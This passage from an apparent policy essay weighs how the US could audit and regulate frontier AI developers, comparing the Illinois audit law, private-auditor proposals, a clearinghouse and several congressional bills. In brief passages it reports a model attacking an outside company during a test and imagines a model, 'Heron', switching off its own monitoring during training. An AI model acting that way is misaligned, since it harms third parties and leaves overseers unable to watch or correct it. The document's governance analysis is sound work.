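The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, though it must normally describe and justify them.

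The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it sets up no system to accredit or inspect them. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme could in principle fill part of this gap, but it would need agreed AI tests to work from. The Act also has no penalty for an auditor who does a careless audit, although a developer that skips its audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

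The audit also covers only compliance with the Act, not whether the models are safe. Each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Boeing broke no rule by withholding its 10-second simulator test, and an AI auditor could likewise find something equally alarming that breaks no rule. The auditor might have grounds to report it under the Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only if it contradicted something the developer had said.

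### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for them. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At level 2 they see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the leading developers soon. They acknowledge that nobody can yet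 carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

Auditors would get access to a model's internal workings and training process, and to the company's staff, governance records and use of computing power. The most sensitive documents might be open to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. At Boeing, an auditor with this access might have heard about the simulator test by interviewing the delegated employees in private. An auditor at level 1 would have relied on Boeing's account, roughly as the FAA did.

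The company would probably still choose and pay its auditor, at least at first. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The public would see a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. A finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

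To check the auditors, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. They suggest that the AI evaluation field set up the accreditation programme itself. That would be quick, but it would let auditors write their own entry requirements. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that already test AI or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and might benefit if more audits were required.

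### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further in changing how auditors are chosen and paid. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract or drop a strict one. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly.

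Advocates of pooled fees often start with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of falsifying its accounts. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to about half the plants, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new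 system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about an AI company's safety practices. But the trial is good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

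The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining would be optional. A company that expected a bad audit could stay out, and the clearinghouse would lose income if its auditors were strict enough to drive companies away. Assigning auditors would not by itself give them access to a company's files or make their reports public, so the clearinghouse would have to make both conditions of joining. A law that made membership compulsory would solve most of these problems, and bills to license AI auditors are already before Congress.

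| Assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | FAA |
| Auditors under the Illinois Act | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
| Auditors under the plan by Brundage and colleagues | Probably the developer, under standard terms | Probably the developer, at first | A new non-profit with government-approved standards |
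| Auditors under the Federation of American Scientists' plan | The clearinghouse | A pool of company fees | The clearinghouse and the government |

### The accounting board as a model

Brundage and colleagues model their auditor of auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the board inspects the audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It is funded by fees on companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

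The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick risky ones, but 46% is still high for a profession with long-established standards. Former board employees also helped KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. People who left an AI authority for the industry would face the same temptation to share its secret tests.

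The board's independence also depends on politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision for procedural reasons, but the SEC's new chairman then pushed out the board's head and later cut its budget. The Federation of American Scientists favours private auditors partly because Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That worry is reasonable, but a clearinghouse under government oversight could face the same political pressure as the accounting board.

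### Are there enough auditors?

The most practical objection to all these plans is that few people can do the work. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, reported that public commenters on AI accountability had complained of too few qualified evaluators, too little money, and poor access to data and computing power. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Demand is also rising, since six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December.

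Rules on independence make the shortage worse. Many of the people best able to audit a leading developer have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A strict authority would have to exclude some of its best candidates, at least from audits of their former employers.

NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* calls the supply of qualified people the "linchpin" of robust evaluations, and NTIA proposed more federal support for training, research and access to systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist groups work together, so that no single firm has to employ experts in all of biology, hacking and company governance. They also want to automate routine checks. The Illinois duty will probably apply to only a handful of companies at first, so a few good teams could cover them all.

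These replies are decent for the first few years but weaker for the clearinghouse. If only three firms can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons and two of them already advise its developer, the clearinghouse has only one firm left to assign. Legislators could start with the few most capable models and add companies as more auditors qualify, which is better than letting weak firms approve every company.

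Training more private auditors would also not solve the FAA's problem if the authority itself had too few experts. The authority would need enough skilled staff to repeat some of the audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and it would have to compete with audit firms and AI companies to hire them.

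## Bills for a US authority with legal powers

Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an auditor, but no federal law requires a developer to let anyone test its models. Several bills in Congress would change that. The most ambitious would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could keep a dangerous model off the market. The more modest would mainly write NIST's testing centre into law.

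### Putting the existing centre into law

One commerce secretary set up the centre, and another could close it. Two bills would prevent that by writing the centre into law.

A House committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026. It would cap the centre's funding at $20 million and order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. The centre has about $15 million this year, so the cap would allow an increase of only about $5 million.

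A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Under the 2026 version, the commerce secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, copied that bill's text into the Great American AI Act, a much larger discussion draft. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money. The appropriations committees would decide each year how much the centre gets, and they could still give it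 $10 million.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect by press release. But a statute that only established the centre would not require developers to hand over models, and the secretary would still choose the director.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The Great American AI Act also contained rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a public body would license, among the Act's defined terms. Another defined term is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and whoever decides what is acceptable would in effect set the minimum standard.

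On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced this part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a realistic 40% of their top speed, would need nine or ten months to do that many calculations.

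A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a company knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. A model below the threshold in 2028 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2026. The NSA's secret threshold under Executive Order 14409 depends on what a model can do, which is more closely related to danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it is covered.

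### Three stronger bills

In November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in the first days of December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and all would let the government block dangerous models.

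| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who sets the criteria | The government, as binding safety standards | The regulator, through its evaluations and licences | The regulator designs the evaluations, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
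| How the government can stop a release | The commerce secretary can block it | The developer needs approval first | The government can block a dangerous model |

The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding standard for what counts as dangerous, so a developer cannot be sure in advance that its model will pass. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government rather than by the companies (ARI, 2026). Only the SAFE AI Act clearly provides for such standards.

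That draft also goes furthest in other ways, such as by making a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties. If a model attacked an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the victim could rely on that rule instead of ordinary negligence law, which applies to AI agents in uncertain ways.

The draft would also let the centre require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into developing models, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Limits on resources would be much easier to enforce than limits on capability growth, because an inspector can count chips, whereas the centre's estimate of how far a model has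 advanced depends heavily on which tests it includes in the average.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, with civil penalties for violations. It also promises "due process", which normally means a company can see the case against it and respond before it is punished. Disclosure by developers would help, but outsiders also need the regulator's own findings, so the duty to publish must apply to the government as well as the companies.

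Timing is the weakest part of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Britain's institute found in May that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continues, those tasks will be about 12 times as long after 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable because the centre has to hire evaluators and write standards, but legislators could bring in the simpler duties first, such as incident reports and access for testers.

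A new statute can also reduce the government's power. Officials now rely on broad older laws, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's models in June, and a bill could replace these with narrower powers. Critics raised this concern about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that *Politico* published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

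### One model under two of the bills

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron in 2029. Heron is better at finding software flaws than any earlier model, and the developer's engineers want to use it on their own code straight away.

If the SAFE AI Act were in force, government evaluators would already be working at the company. They would test Heron before the engineers could use it, because the draft covers internal use as well as release to customers. Suppose the standard allows a model to break into a copy of a hospital's network in at most 1 of 20 attempts, and Heron succeeds in 6. The company would have to improve its safeguards and have Heron retested. If it released Heron anyway, it could face civil penalties, and the commerce secretary could block the release.

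Under the MONITOR Act, an independent verification organisation would run the tests and report to the regulator, which would decide whether to approve Heron. If the tests were the same and the report was honest, the result could well be the same.

The difference between government evaluators and private verifiers would matter when testers found something they were not looking for. Suppose one of the developer's researchers casually mentions that an early version of Heron switched off its own monitoring during training. A government evaluator could tell the Commerce Department immediately. A private verifier would have to decide whether the incident belonged in its report, and the developer might be its biggest client. Boeing engineers working on the FAA's behalf knew about an alarming simulator test and apparently never told the agency. Congress could reduce the risk of verifiers staying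 silent by having the regulator assign them and by requiring them to report any serious danger they learn of.

Government evaluators who share an office with a company for years may start to see things its way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one plant, usually to seven years. An AI regulator could do the same, though it would have fewer companies to rotate its staff among.

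It would also have to find those people. Fifteen evaluators at each of five developers would be 75 people, almost as many as the 82 full-time staff that NIST's entire AI budget supports. Private verifiers could offer higher salaries, and supporters also expect competition among them to produce better tests. In an endorsement of the July bill published on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such organisations, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" can. But competition may not improve the tests if developers choose the verifiers, because a verifier can then win business by being quick and lenient.

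The two bills also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act keeps Heron off the market until the regulator approves it, so an administration that disliked the developer could hurt it by waiting. Under the SAFE AI Act, a model that officials wrongly believe has met the standard can be released unless the secretary acts, so an administration close to the developer could help it by not intervening.

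### When the tests are late

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress make evaluations of frontier models mandatory, but its plan would let a developer release a model after a deadline even if the government had not finished testing it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, objects that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". The rule would not have real force until the centre had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The think tank also questions OpenAI's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build an industry from nothing. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

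An example shows how much capacity matters. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and the centre needs four weeks for each, so it can test 13 of the 20. If companies may release models at the deadline, seven a year reach the public without a finished test. If they must wait for the test, seven models are waiting at the end of the first year and 14 at the end of the second. A model submitted then waits more than a year, by which time it is probably obsolete.

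Congress has tried two rules for new chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could normally start production after 90 days unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress closed this gap by requiring the agency to decide on each chemical before production could start. Reviews then often ran well past 90 days because the agency lacked staff, and manufacturers complained about the backlog.

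A strict deadline can also make a review worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but the basic worry is reasonable, because an official about to miss a deadline has a reason to stop asking questions.

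For AI, the better rule is probably that a model can't be released until it has been tested, as long as Congress also funds enough testers. Fees from developers could pay for many of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and a few million dollars per model would be a small part of what a frontier developer spends. The regulator should receive the same fee whether or not a model passes. A company should also be able to ask a court to order a decision if the regulator takes unreasonably long.

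OpenAI's proposal included liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies that had passed the tests. Developers would then have a reason to be careful even when the centre was too busy to check. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI stated this as a single principle, so legislators would have to write the legal standard needed to apply it.

### Would a regulator cost NIST its cooperation with industry?

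The case against putting these powers inside NIST is that companies talk to it because it cannot punish them. If staff at its testing centre could block a product based on what they saw in a developer's models, company lawyers would probably tell employees to answer only the questions they were asked. That caution could spread to the rest of NIST, where engineers rely on companies to explain problems with encryption or industrial equipment.

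Aviation offers some evidence that people report mistakes more readily to a body with no power over their careers. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses in confidence, but many did not trust the agency because it could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, removed names before passing on the information, and has since received more than two million reports.

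But voluntary cooperation gives the centre only the access that developers choose to offer. If a regulator had a legal right to test models, some developers would speak to it less candidly, but it could test models from companies that have no reason to cooperate voluntarily. That trade-off seems worthwhile for the most dangerous models, but not for most of NIST's other work.

Congress could avoid much of the conflict by separating the two jobs. NIST would develop tests and keep its confidential relationships, and another office would order tests of particular models and decide on releases. The study in the AI Security and Innovation Act could examine this option. The SAFE AI Act would instead give the existing centre power to limit how fast companies develop AI, which would worsen the conflict if the centre stayed inside NIST. A separate office would, however, need enough experts of its own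 to understand NIST's tests and notice when they were wrong.

### Is Commerce the right department?

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. The centre already has the job of opposing foreign rules for American technology, which would become even more awkward if it also wrote such rules at home. A secretary who wants American companies to win the AI race may hesitate to delay the leading American model.

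Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that it usually put promotion first. In 1974, Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress also removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel. The FAA later approved the 737 MAX anyway, so changing an agency's official purpose does not guarantee strict oversight.

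Commerce has relevant experience because it already contains a regulator as well as NIST. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports and fines companies that break the rules. The department also took Anthropic's two models off the market in June, which suggests it does not always side with industry. The bigger problem in that episode was that presidential advisers and business leaders shaped the outcome, and they could do the same to a regulator in any department.

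A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would instead require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department already deals with cyberattacks on American infrastructure, but this emergency power would not provide a system for testing models before something goes wrong.

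Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence in September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI far more capable than people. A new department would have no duty to promote the industry, but it would need years to recruit staff and would have to take many of them from NIST's centre.

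### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has traditionally protected regulators from political pressure by limiting the grounds on which a president can dismiss them. A 1914 law, for example, allows the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

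In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

This rules out the most familiar design for an independent AI regulator, a commission whose members serve fixed terms and can be fired only for misconduct. Congress could still write that protection into a bill but could not count on a court to enforce it for officials who make rules and punish companies. The decision changes less for an agency with a single director, because the Court had already held in *Seila Law* (2020) that the president could dismiss the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

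The Supreme Court has treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a special case, describing it in May 2025 as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own historical tradition. A new AI regulator would have no such history.

A president who disliked a finding could therefore replace the person in charge, much as the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the testing centre after four days. Fixed terms and required qualifications might still discourage this, because a dismissal would be more visible and the Senate might have to confirm a successor. But Congress has to focus mainly on rules that apply to whoever holds the job.

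### Safeguards that do not depend on who is in charge

The most useful of these is a precise duty in the statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The Supreme Court limited this in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) to specific actions that the law requires. A judge could enforce a duty such as "the director shall publish the results within 30 days of a model's release", but could hardly enforce "the director shall promote transparency".

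In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reports on models. A legal duty to publish would have made that instruction illegal and given staff a good reason to refuse it. The statute would need an exception for secrets that help attackers. Congress could keep the exception narrow by requiring a public summary of every result and a full classified version for its own committees.

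A publication duty also helps outsiders sue. Courts require a concrete injury, so a person normally cannot sue an agency for being too lenient with somebody else. But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that they argued the law required a political group to disclose. Without a similar opening, only developers would regularly challenge an AI regulator, and it would learn to expect lawsuits when it blocked a model but not when it approved one.

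Developers also need an effective way to appeal. Under any of the three stronger bills, they could probably challenge a blocked release or a refused licence in court, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows review of final agency decisions unless another law prevents it. An unfavourable report from a private verifier is harder to challenge because it is not a government decision. The developer might have to wait for the regulator to act on the report, and customers could have read it by then.

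A company can appeal a government decision even when some of the evidence is secret. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though the classified evidence stayed secret. Similarly, an AI developer could see the method, the pass mark and a description of the failure, while a judge examined the test questions in private.

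Inspectors general could investigate the regulator from the inside, but they have weak protection against dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But belonging to Congress also prevents GAO from running the regulator. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO could still audit the regulator every year, compare its treatment of similar models and check whether it met its deadlines. To do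 this, GAO would need staff who understood classified tests and a clear right to see those tests.

These measures would not stop a determined president from appointing a director who interprets every duty as narrowly as possible, but they would make the result easier to see and give judges and legislators something definite to enforce.

### State laws and the next Congress

For more than a year, Congress argued mainly about whether a federal AI law should override state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The first FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a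 draft that combined an override of state laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Companies have a fair argument for a single set of rules. A developer releases the same model in all 50 states, so it gains little from writing several slightly different safety reports about it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate deserves less weight because it rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption.

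The stronger bills now treat federal law as a minimum. Trahan's November revision, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all let states keep more protective rules. This protects the public if a federal regulator is weak or loses its director. Illinois, for instance, could keep requiring annual audits even if the federal government stopped enforcing its own law. But developers might have to satisfy a federal evaluator and several states at once. Congress could reduce the duplication by letting states accept a federal test report and still ask for more.

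The override was also what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law, so companies have less reason to support one without it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

All of these bills have little time left to pass, because they expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, which improves the chances of a strong bill there. But sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, and will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
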